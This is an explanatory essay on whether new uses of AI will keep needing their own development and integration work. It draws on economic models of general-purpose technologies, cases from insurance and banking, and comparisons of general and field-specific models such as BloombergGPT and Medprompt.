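# Does each new use of AI need its own research and development, or can AI do that work?

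## What work does it take to make an AI system do a new job?

Most well-known AI products of 2026, including ChatGPT and Claude, are built on a foundation model, a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. When released, such a model can explain what a home insurance policy usually covers and what a plumber usually charges. It cannot yet settle a claim for a burst pipe at any particular insurer, because nobody has given it that insurer's rules, access to the customer's file or permission to pay out money.

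An *application* is a use of AI in a particular line of work, such as handling insurance claims. So far, people have had to do two kinds of work to turn a general model into a working application. *Development work* is the research and engineering that gives a system the ability to do a new kind of task. It includes preparing data, training, building tools and testing. *Integration work* fits a capable system into an organisation by arranging access rights, connecting it to other software, changing procedures, setting up checks and getting legal approval. Researchers disagree about whether people will have to keep doing this work for each new application as AI improves.

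### How a model comes by a skill

Pretraining is the first and broadest phase. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, which repeatedly predicts the next word (or piece of a word). An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make its predictions slightly better. The network gains wide knowledge and fluency but isn't trained for any particular job.

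Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training, and it teaches the model particular skills and behaviour. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good work so that it produces similar work. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment of AI.

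Reinforcement learning with an automatic score is an especially important form of post-training here. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. A simulated task with such a score is called a *training environment*. The method suits work that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. It is less suited to handling insurance claims, because no program can immediately check whether a settlement was fair.

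A model can also learn from the prompt, the text that a user or software gives it. Five worked examples of settled claims in the prompt may be enough for it to handle a sixth in the same way. The model's weights don't change, so each new session needs the examples again.

Finally, continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the developer running a new training project. A human claims handler is normally better at her job after a year, without her employer having to send her back to school.

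### An insurer that wants AI to settle claims

Suppose a home insurer wants an AI system to handle claims, starting with burst pipes. Somebody first has to specify what the system receives (a form, photographs, a plumber's invoice), what it must decide, and when it must pass a claim to a person. The claims manual covers much of this, but not how an experienced adjuster spots a padded invoice, because nobody ever wrote that down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) emphasise such tacit knowledge in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model cannot pick it up passively from text, so they expect the cycle of trial and correction to start again in each sector, and for more complex tasks perhaps in each organisation.

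The next step is to collect data and expert examples. The insurer pulls closed claims, removes the names and asks its best adjusters to mark which decisions were right and why. The number of examples can be small. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, built agents for customer support. An agent is a system in which a model works through several steps and uses software tools. Three analysts judged each sample conversation and wrote down their reasons, and the team found that a few hundred good labels were enough to build an effective automatic check. This step can also be slow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with twenty teams that had put agents into use or into pilots. Two of them had spent months collecting and labelling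 data because they lacked public data.

Then somebody adapts the model, though many teams now do little of this. Fourteen of the twenty teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did no training of their own and wrote prompts for an off-the-shelf model. Five used supervised fine-tuning, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. The teams explained that training takes a lot of effort and that they would have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the underlying model. The sample is small, its first teams came from the researchers' own professional network, and the interviews date from 2025. Still, the same reasons would apply to the invented insurer, which would probably begin with a long and careful prompt.

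The model then needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. For burst pipes, one tool might fetch the policy, another work out the payout and a third order the payment. Nubank's agent for customers whose bank card has not arrived shows how much the tools can matter. Its first version could only search help articles and hand the customer to a person. Later versions followed a written routine, looked up the parcel and issued a new card themselves. Over ten variants, the share of customers who got their answer without a human rose by 29 percentage points, and a satisfaction score taken right after the conversation rose by 37. These are the company's own figures, and the variants differed in several ways at once, sometimes including the model, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the tools.

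Testing is the closest thing development has to a final step. *AlphaEval (2026)*, which presents a set of tests drawn from companies' real requirements, also surveyed 27 firms that sell AI products and found that 63% had low confidence that a model update improved what they sold. Tests can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which indicated that someone had already noticed the sepsis. The insurer could make the same mistake by testing on old files that still contain the adjuster's closing notes.

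Once the system settles test claims well, the insurer must connect it to the customer records, the policy database and the payment system, each with its own access rights and logs, before it can settle real claims. A model may repeat a payment order that seemed to fail, so sending the same order twice must pay the customer only once. Gupta and colleagues advise building these connections before writing any prompts, because the connections outlast each generation of models. In five of the twenty cases in Pan and colleagues' study, the difficulty of fitting an agent to old systems and their security rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

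Procedures have to change as well, including who reviews the system's decisions and how adjusters spend their day. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a real counterpart to the invented insurer. In Project Nemo, in Australia, seven AI agents check claims of under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut, and a human makes every payout decision. Allianz also trains its Australian staff to challenge the system's recommendations, and it compares the system's outputs with how claims turned out. For German pet insurance, by contrast, software processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with no human step, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Many insurers seem not to redesign their procedures. According to draft minutes of the *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) of the NAIC, the association of US state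 insurance commissioners, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August 2026 that too many companies adopt AI tools without redesigning their operations around them. He said this happens without anyone planning it, when a pilot works and more people use the tool but the process around it never catches up.

The last step is approval, both inside and outside the company. Imsirovic points out that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, because more computing time, better tools or wider permissions change what the same model can do. The rules also vary by place. According to NAIC (2026), 24 US states and the District of Columbia had adopted its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI by May 2026, and four more states had their own rules or guidance. In the European Union, the AI Act sets heavy requirements for systems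 that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Claims systems outside the Act's high-risk and prohibited classes come under existing insurance law. For these systems, EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, asks for measures including record-keeping, explainability and human oversight.

### What the next insurer has to do again

For the burst-pipe example, the table gives a rough estimate of how much of this work a second insurer would have to repeat, and how much a company in another industry would.

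| Step | Kind of work | At the next insurer | In another industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the task | Development | In part: policies and payout rules differ | Yes |
| Gather data and expert examples | Development | In part: some claims look alike everywhere | Yes |
| Adapt the model | Development | Little, if both can use the same adapted model or prompt | Yes, where the general model falls short |
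| Build tools and a harness | Development | Little for the harness, more for the tools | The harness carries over in part, the tools hardly |
| Test | Development | Yes, on its own claims | Yes |
| Connect to existing systems | Integration | Yes | Yes |
| Change procedures | Integration | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain approval | Integration | Yes | Yes, under different rules |

*Domain-specific R&D* is development work done for one field that does not carry over to others, and the last column suggests there is plenty of it. The line between development and integration is not always clear. For a tool that fetches a policy, the general design is development work, while connecting it to one company's database is integration work. A "yes" also doesn't indicate how much effort the work takes, since an experienced team may finish a second project in a fraction of the time of the first.

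Nubank reused some of its work from one AI agent to the next but had to repeat the rest. Gupta and colleagues used one framework for five support agents, covering card delivery, card management, credit limits, overdue debt and product questions. The routines, tools and scoring rules still differed between agents, even though all five were in a single department of one bank. Customers rated the card-management agent about one point below expert human staff and the debt agent almost 24 points below. Pan and colleagues found that the custom test sets built by the teams in their study were also hard to reuse in other deployments, because the tasks were so specific. Allianz says in an article that its Project Nemo went live quickly, in under 100 days. But the system handles one kind of small claim in one country, and Allianz was still exploring travel delays and simple car claims when the article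 appeared.

Some of the work has to be redone even when the job hasn't changed. When Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before it answered, because the new model followed instructions more literally and its instructions didn't include that step. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, but someone had to notice it first, which the tests made possible.

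### Three views of where this is going

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared three expectations about what will have to happen before AI can take on, for example, an industrial design workflow.

The *applications view* is that people must do development and integration work for each new application of AI. Byrnes attributes this view to economists and to others who regard AI as a normal technology. The economists expect this work to be needed because of their model of how general inventions spread. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of the view. They grant that each advance in method reduces the effort needed in some fields, and that a translation program, for example, is now almost trivial to build. But they see no such trend in consequential work that is hard to simulate and where mistakes do serious damage.

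On the *automated-development view*, the work remains necessary but AI systems will do it. Byrnes ascribes this view to researchers who expect today's kind of language model to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses AGI to mean AI that could, for example, found a company and build it into a large business with no human help. AI systems would then collect the design firm's data, build the tools and run the tests without any human labour.

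Byrnes himself holds the *single-design view*, that one future AI design will learn any job by itself, so nobody will need a separate development or integration project for industrial design or any other job. He compares this to people. There are billions of copies of roughly one human brain design, and a copy that wants to do industrial design "can just figure it out".

Byrnes worded all three positions himself and attributed the first two to people he disagrees with, so those two are blunter than their holders might like. The positions are still useful because they separate the question of who does the work from whether it has to be done at all. Under both the applications view and the automated-development view, each new use of AI needs its own project, but the two differ over who will carry it out. The automated-development view and the single-design view both predict that people will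 stop doing this work, and differ over whether a project is still needed. Evidence that AI can write its own tools and tests would therefore count against the applications view without supporting Byrnes's position, which requires evidence that a system can take on a new use without its own project.

Byrnes groups "development and integration" together, but an AI might be able to do the first without the second. At the invented insurer, for example, an AI that had taught itself everything about burst pipes would still be unable to use the payment system until somebody gave it access.

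This matters to forecasters because it affects how a gain in general ability spreads. Suppose a new model reasons much better than the last. If people must build each application, the gain reaches occupations one at a time, as firms find the staff and money for each project, and claims handlers may feel it years before or after industrial designers do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this pattern, with effects on different timescales in different sectors. If AI systems do the development work, many projects can run at once, and the remaining delays come from steps that still depend on people, such as access and approval. If one design can learn any job, the gain reaches claims handlers, designers and bookkeepers at about the same time.

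## Why do economists of technology expect each application to need its own research?

Economists call a technology *general-purpose* when many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further invention in those sectors. The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer are the usual examples, and many economists now expect AI to be another. Economists who study how such technologies spread have repeatedly found that buying one does little for a firm until someone works out how to use it in that line of business. The applications view is based largely on this finding.

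### A model of general technologies

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form in a working paper that became a journal article in 1995. Their model contains one general technology and many sectors that could use it. Call the quality of the general technology *z*. Firms in each sector choose their own level of technology, *T*, and reach it by doing research and development (R&D). For the home insurer that wants AI to settle burst-pipe claims, *T* stands for how far it has got with labelling examples, building tools and testing. In slightly simplified form, the firms choose the *T* that makes this as large as possible:

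Π(*w*, *z*, *T*) − C(*T*)

Here Π is the sector's return, *w* is the price of the general technology, and C(*T*) is the cost of the sector's R&D. The central assumption is that a higher *z* raises the return on each further step of *T*, which means the cross-derivative of Π with respect to *z* and *T* is positive. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this *innovational complementarity*.

In an invented example that ignores the price, the insurer's return is *z* × *T* and its R&D costs *T*²/2, both in millions of dollars.

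| Technology level *T* | R&D cost | Net gain if *z* = 2 | Net gain if *z* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | **2** | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

When the general technology has quality 2, the insurer does best at level 2 and spends 2 million dollars on R&D. When quality rises to 3, it does best at level 3 and spends 4.5 million. The insurer does more of its own research when the general technology improves. This follows from treating the two as complements, although one might expect smarter AI to need less adapting.

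The zeros in the top row come from the simple formula I chose for the return. An insurer can gain something from an off-the-shelf chatbot that drafts letters. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's original model doesn't require the zeros, since it assumes only that better general technology makes further R&D more rewarding. They write that most such technologies work by "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions".

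They used the model mainly to argue that everybody would invest too little. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody other than the decision-maker, and the model has a vertical one, between the maker of the general technology and its users. Suppose a developer could raise quality from 2 to 3 for 3 million dollars, and that insurers and industrial designers both have the returns in the table. Each sector would gain 2.5 million, so the total gain of 5 million would exceed the cost. But if the developer can collect only 40% of that gain through its prices, it would receive 2 million, so it leaves the technology as it is. Users also invest too little, because their own R&D makes the general technology more valuable and part of that value goes to the developer.

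There is also a horizontal externality between sectors that use the technology. Suppose the developer can now collect 80% of the gain, but only the insurers have begun R&D. The developer would earn $2 million from the improvement, still less than the cost. If the designers begin R&D too, the developer would earn $4 million and go ahead. The insurers would then get a better technology and keep $500,000 of the benefit, which the designers had no reason to consider when deciding whether to begin R&D. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, infer that weak incentives in one sector can reduce innovation across the system. Progress in each sector can also help pay for general technology that makes R&D worthwhile in others.

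### The inventing that users do

The model assumes that sector R&D matters but doesn't measure how much of it there is. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied this R&D directly in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*. They called it *co-invention*, the inventing that users do to make a technology useful to them. The term covers both development and integration. For example, a bank that wanted cash machines needed new software and also had to change how it dealt with its customers.

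They studied the move from mainframes to client/server computing around 1990. A mainframe is a large central computer that runs nearly everything. In a client/server system, desktop PCs run the parts people see, and other machines on the network, called servers, manage the databases. PCs were much easier to use, and in the late 1980s technologists expected users to switch fairly quickly. The sales and market value of companies that made traditional large systems fell sharply. But many users waited, and mainframe capacity in corporate data centres kept growing during the early switch, though more slowly than before.

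To find out why, Bresnahan and Greenstein used surveys that covered more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States. They tested and rejected the popular explanations, including that suppliers had locked their customers in and that computing departments were obstructing the change. Co-invention costs fitted the evidence better. These costs were higher for complex or unusual applications, and ready-made software tools couldn't easily reduce them. Hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computing centre's budget, so cheaper machines could reduce total costs only by a limited amount.

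This is good evidence that a better technology can spread slowly because its users have to do some inventing themselves. It is weaker evidence about development work in particular. Many of these organisations already had programs for payroll or reservations and wanted to run them on a new kind of system, which is closer to integration than to development. The economists also had to use indirect measures of co-invention costs, because no survey recorded them directly.

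The costs vary widely between uses of the same technology. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb discuss research by Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein on 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Establishments in large cities, where expertise is easier to find, were more likely to adopt advanced internet applications such as software for managing customer relationships. Those in smaller places were somewhat more likely to adopt email and web browsing, which take little expertise and are especially useful to firms far from their business partners. Using a chatbot to draft letters resembles the email case, while letting it settle burst-pipe claims is more like adopting the customer-management software.

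Spending money on co-invention does not guarantee a result. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Dranove and colleagues (2014) on electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers reduced their costs, but only after several years. Hospitals without such a local pool of workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adopting the records.

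### Electric factories and the J-curve

Economists' favourite example of slow co-invention is the electric factory. David (1989) compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, to explain why computers then seemed to add so little to productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. They gained little, because the factory still worked in much the same way. The large gains came after owners gave machines their own motors, arranged the building around the flow of production, and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

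All this took time, and in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, drawing on David's analysis, dates clear gains in the productivity statistics to nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882.

The lag is not always 40 years. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that American firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, while the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), put the lag for computing at about fifty years, counting from the transistor and the basic principles of computer design in the late 1940s. Counting from the first microprocessors, in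 the early 1970s, would give about half that. The history supports the claim that users' work takes time, but it isn't enough to predict how much time AI will need.

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg built the delay into a model of economic growth. Each new general technology prompts firms to invest in the inputs that go with it. Output and productivity grow slowly or fall until enough of these inputs exist, and then growth speeds up.

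Some of that fall may come from the way statisticians measure productivity, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose ten claims handlers settle 1,000 claims a month, and the insurer takes two of them off claims for a year to label examples and write procedures for an AI system. The other eight settle 800, so measured output per worker falls by 20%. The two have made something valuable, but the insurer doesn't sell it, and statisticians mostly don't count it. Once the system works, the ten might settle 1,300 claims a month. Measured productivity then jumps, partly because statisticians don't count the procedures as an input either. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs, forming a J. The three economists estimated that correcting for such uncounted investments connected with computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity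 at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

So poor productivity figures in the early years of AI don't show that it has failed, but they aren't a sign of future success either, because a company that wastes a year on a useless project has the same dip in productivity.

### Methods, applications and the ladder of generality

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI by separating three stages that people often conflate. Researchers invent *methods*, such as large language models. Companies use the methods to build *applications* for particular purposes. People and organisations then decide whether to *adopt* the applications, and have to change their habits if they do. Each stage moves at its own speed, and a sudden advance in methods doesn't by itself produce applications or adoption. They therefore think that economic effects would arrive gradually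 even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast.

They picture the history of computing as a *ladder of generality*, on which each higher rung reduces the effort programmers need for a new task. Machine learning was one such rung, because programmers could collect training examples instead of devising rules for each task. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, went further. Given little more than the rules of chess and enough computing power, it learned to beat any human by playing against itself. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, each rung lowers the cost of reaching a given level of *T*.

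Each rung saves effort, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the effort to reach zero, because AI systems can't practise as quickly and safely in almost any important field as they can in chess. AlphaZero could learn within hours because nobody is hurt when it loses a game. A system that learned to settle insurance claims by trial and error would make its errors with customers' money, so its developer would have to go slowly, as the makers of self-driving cars did. Much of what it learned would be tacit knowledge about one insurer, and privacy rules might stop insurers from pooling the rest. Some fields have stricter limits. Learning which economic policies work may require trying them on people, and societies are unlikely to let AI developers do this quickly.

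Another argument is that AI products can need a lot of ordinary software even when they use general methods. The systems that recommend posts on social media rely on increasingly general machine learning, but the business rules, screens and other parts around it can still come to about a million lines of code. Many AI researchers believe in the "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a valuable observation about methods but a poor guide to products.

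That example shows that the work exists, but not that people have to do it. Baily and colleagues already count coding agents, which can edit files and run tests on their own, among the inventions that generative AI has prompted.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on safety also needs some care. In earlier research, they compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing insurance risk or predicting child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually some form of regression. They give safety as a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. This does limit how fast AI spreads. But if an organisation could build a newer system and doesn't trust it, the obstacle is checking and approving the system, so making development cheaper or unnecessary wouldn't help much.

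### When the invention is a way of inventing

The case for the applications view is weaker if sector R&D becomes very cheap. This might happen through what economists call an *invention in the method of invention*, which gives researchers a new way to make many products. Cockburn and colleagues argued that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, might be both such an invention and a general-purpose technology. They describe Atomwise, a start-up that trained networks to predict how molecules would act on living things. It used this approach to look for medicines and then for agents against crop diseases. No new drug from such methods had reached the market when they wrote.

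The idea goes back to Zvi Griliches's research on hybrid maize, which is a good test of whether better methods end the need for local work. Breeders could get 15 to 20% more grain per acre by crossing genetically different plants. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) called this a new method of innovating and stressed that breeders then had to develop good hybrids separately for each locality. Farmers in parts of Iowa were planting hybrids on a tenth of their maize land by 1936, but farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that share until after 1948.

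Southern farmers often had no suitable hybrid maize to plant. Seed companies first entered the areas where they expected the largest profits, and their costs depended on how different a new area was from those they already served. Public research stations in the Southeast produced few useful hybrids before the mid-1940s, and breeders there had to deal with more insects and disease. But some of the work carried over between regions. A hybrid often did well to the east or west of its home, where the growing season was about as long, and quite a few hybrids from the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region, also suited the Southwest.

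AI applications may well follow the same pattern. If so, the amount of new R&D depends on how much the new use differs from the old one, so adapting one insurer's system for another insurer would take less R&D than adapting it for a hospital. A new method could then shorten the work in each case, but not eliminate it.

Cockburn and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about machine learning. They expected each use to depend on access to a large, detailed data set as well as on the algorithm. They presented their chapter at a conference in 2017, before foundation models came into wide use. Their point now needs revising because companies that start from a foundation model can often manage with far less data of their own. Nubank did, though its teams still had to label some data.

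Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. Their examples include repairing imperfect telescope images, creating simulated copies of industrial processes, and generating a range of design options. Some of their evidence shows only that researchers are interested. In 2023, for example, the number of public companies that mentioned AI close to words such as "research" in conference calls rose suddenly to about 60 a quarter. Such mentions are weak evidence of how much cheaper research has become. The economists also leave open whether AI saves time on writing once people have reviewed and edited its drafts. And they warn that firms may fail to reorganise, citing Bresnahan's observation that earlier AI spread mainly where firms needed little further invention, such as in companies that were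 highly digital from the start.

In the model, cheaper R&D can lead a firm to spend more on R&D. If a new research method halves the cost of every level of *T*, the insurer at quality 3 now does best at level 6, with a return of 18 million dollars and R&D costs of 9 million. That is twice what it spent before, because much more R&D has become worthwhile. But if level 3 already settles every claim properly and further work adds nothing, spending falls from 4.5 million dollars to 2.25 million. Whether cheaper R&D raises or lowers spending therefore depends on how much is left to improve, which will differ between settling claims for burst pipes and developing cancer drugs.

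### Would general AI still be capital?

Steven Byrnes thinks economists make their mistake earlier, when they classify AI as capital. Economists traditionally divide the inputs to production into labour, which is human work, and capital, which includes machines and buildings. An injection-moulding machine is capital, and somebody has to find a use for it, install it and run it. AGI in Byrnes's sense, which he says doesn't exist yet, could look for its own uses, and calling it capital would assume that somebody else has to look for them.

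Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model rests on the same assumption. Firms buy *z* from outside, and people at the firms produce *T*. This is natural for a dynamo but would be odd for an AI system that could label the claims, write the tools and run the tests itself.

Byrnes also argues from prices. When a population grows, wages don't have to collapse, because more people find more things worth doing. When factories make more of a product, each unit tends to get cheaper as they gain experience. AGI would combine these effects, because more copies would find more to do, keeping demand for them high, and producing them would make the next copies cheaper. Byrnes concludes that the market would never settle at a stable price and that the number of copies would explode. He sees a precedent in humanity's growth from a few thousand individuals to 8 billion.

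Defenders of economics who have debated Byrnes reply that the field does more than divide the economy crudely into workers and machines. Economists treat skills as *human capital*, for example, and they routinely study markets that balance at each moment while prices and quantities keep changing. These critics also doubt that the loop would run so freely, because chips or electricity could become scarce, and designing around a shortage may involve many steps that have to happen one after another. Byrnes answers that AGI needs no rare ingredient, since human intelligence runs on sugar, water and oxygen. He is probably right that scarcity wouldn't stop the process forever. But the brain took a very long time to evolve, and its existence doesn't show how quickly anyone could redesign a chip factory.

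Much of this dispute is about what AI will be able to do. An economist who doesn't expect AI to start companies has little reason to treat it as labour, and Byrnes accepts this as a legitimate position. He complains about economists who never consider the alternative, or who assume today's kind of AI in their forecasts without saying so.

He has a good point about the historical evidence. Steam engines, dynamos and mainframes had very different uses, but none of them could redesign a factory. Their histories give many examples of how long people take to co-invent, but they don't show how long it takes when the technology does a large share of the work. Business computing comes closest, because suppliers sold software tools meant to make the users' job easier. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that these tools couldn't easily reduce the cost of complex and unusual applications, which supports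 the applications view. That support is limited, though, because no software tool of 1994 could ask an adjuster why she distrusted a plumber's invoice.

### Three versions of the model

The model can represent all three views of where AI is going if we add a fixed cost of integration, *F*, which a firm must pay before it gains anything. If *F* is 3 million dollars, the insurer in the first table would not adopt AI at quality 2, where its best net gain before subtracting *F* is 2 million, but would adopt it at quality 3, where that gain is 4.5 million. A sector with a higher *F* would adopt the same technology later.

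| View | Effect of better general AI on the return to sector R&D | Cost of sector R&D | Integration cost *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Raises it | Falls in some fields, but people still do the work | Remains for each application |
| Automated-development | Raises it | Falls steeply, because AI does the work | Remains, though AI may do part of it |
| Single-design | Removes it, once the AI can learn the job itself | No longer matters | Disappears as a separate project |

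On the automated-development view, improving the general technology also lowers the cost of R&D. In the original example, a rise in quality from 2 to 3 took the insurer from level 2 to level 3. If the same improvement also halves the cost of R&D, the insurer goes from level 2 to level 6. People who hold this view should therefore expect far more field-specific development than today, in more fields, with few humans involved.

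In Byrnes's single-design view, general ability substitutes for the insurer's own R&D instead of complementing it, much as a firm that can hire an experienced adjuster has less reason to run a training course. Suppose a general system achieves by itself the results that used to require level 3. The insurer then receives a return of 9 million dollars without any R&D, and it does none if further development would add nothing. It still has to pay *F*. Byrnes expects this cost to disappear too, but that requires a separate argument.

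A drop in companies' own R&D spending wouldn't be enough to confirm his view. The insurer with nothing left to improve also spent less, but only because its research had become cheaper. Comparing a system built for one field with the newest general model on that field's work would be more informative. If the specialised system keeps doing better, sector R&D still earns a return, but if the general model catches up each time without any help from the field, the central assumption of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model is starting to fail.

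## Do general models replace systems built for one field?

An insurer that wants AI to settle burst-pipe claims could buy a system trained on insurance files, or it could write a long prompt for the newest general model. If the general model did the job equally well, the insurer would have little reason to pay for the training. Companies in finance, medicine and law have faced this choice since 2023, and in law the answer has changed twice.

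Developers can specialise a system by training the model's weights on data from the field. They can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model other resources, such as a search index of court decisions and instructions on how to use it. People often confuse these two approaches when they argue about whether general models replace specialised systems.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while and pleases them. Progress then stalls, and a simpler method that uses far more computing power overtakes their work. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it, which Sutton identifies as search and learning,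 eventually perform better.

Many chess researchers, for example, had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Sutton chose these examples, and in all of them it is easy to tell whether a program has succeeded.

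In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that Sutton's lesson has never held for products such as recommender systems, which still need a lot of ordinary code. This is a fair point, but it doesn't conflict much with Sutton's, because he never claimed that learning would make business rules or user interfaces unnecessary. The need for such code also doesn't show that a model trained for one field will beat a general model in the same product.

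A general *method* is different from a general *model*. The method behind AlphaZero works for several games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each of them. Sutton could therefore be right about methods even if every field needed its own model. He warns against researchers building in knowledge by hand, so he would have no obvious objection to a company that trains a model on thousands of legal tasks. We have to compare that company's model with a general model to find out whether the general one can replace it.

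### The first tests: finance and medicine

Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried the most expensive form of specialisation, training a model from scratch. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which has 50 billion weights. The collection of training text held 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. *FinGPT* (2023), which presents a rival project, puts the cost of training at 2.67 million dollars. The model was much better at finance than the general models Bloomberg compared it with. It scored 75 at judging the tone of financial news and posts, while three general models, one of them more than three times its size, scored between 51 and 53.

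OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, without extra training, on eight sets of financial tasks. It compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT where possible, and with small models trained for a single task. The table shows four of the eight. The last row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the others give F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both wrong labels and missed ones.

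| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the tone of news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classify headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Find names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answer a series of questions on company accounts | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat the finance model on three of these tasks, with a large margin on the one that needed the most reasoning. The small models did best on headlines and names, but they could be very narrow. The program that scored 82.7 at finding names had been trained on similar financial agreements, and the same kind of program scored only 17.2 when trained on general text.

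The comparison has gaps. Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and their version of the headline test had six categories instead of Bloomberg's nine. They couldn't include Bloomberg's internal tests, which were closest to the company's intended use of the model. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. A finance model of GPT-4's size might well have beaten GPT-4, but Bloomberg would have had to fund it from one industry's revenue, while OpenAI could spread its costs over customers in every industry.

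BloombergGPT was good evidence that training on financial text improves a model of a given size, but it doesn't follow that a bank should prefer such a model to the best general one it can buy. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) still cites BloombergGPT as proof that specialised models are more effective in finance.

In medicine, the leading model was Med-PaLM 2, a general Google model with further training on medical questions. It had scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% when its prompt contained five fixed examples. Nori, Lee and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, developed a method called Medprompt to close this gap by changing only the prompt (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, 2023).

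Medprompt starts with a set of exam questions and their correct answers. GPT-4 answers each one, writing out its reasoning, and the software discards the questions it gets wrong. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar questions in the set and adds them to the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning for each. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the software takes the most frequent answer.

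This raised GPT-4's score on MedQA to 90.2%. Nothing in the procedure is specific to medicine. Compared with GPT-4 without examples, it added an average of 7.1 percentage points on the medical tests and 7.3 points on exams in other subjects, including law, accounting and nursing. In a separate trial, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with examples of reasoning it had written itself and 83.8% with examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions until the prompt was final. GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest, so they probably hadn't fitted the prompt to the test.

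But Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 have different base models, so we can't tell from this result how much medical training helps. To measure that, someone would have to give GPT-4 the same training or Med-PaLM 2 the same prompt. Medprompt also needed medical data, though not for training. And its lead was not always large. On a test about research abstracts, it scored 82.0% to Med-PaLM 2's 81.8%, a difference of one question in 500.

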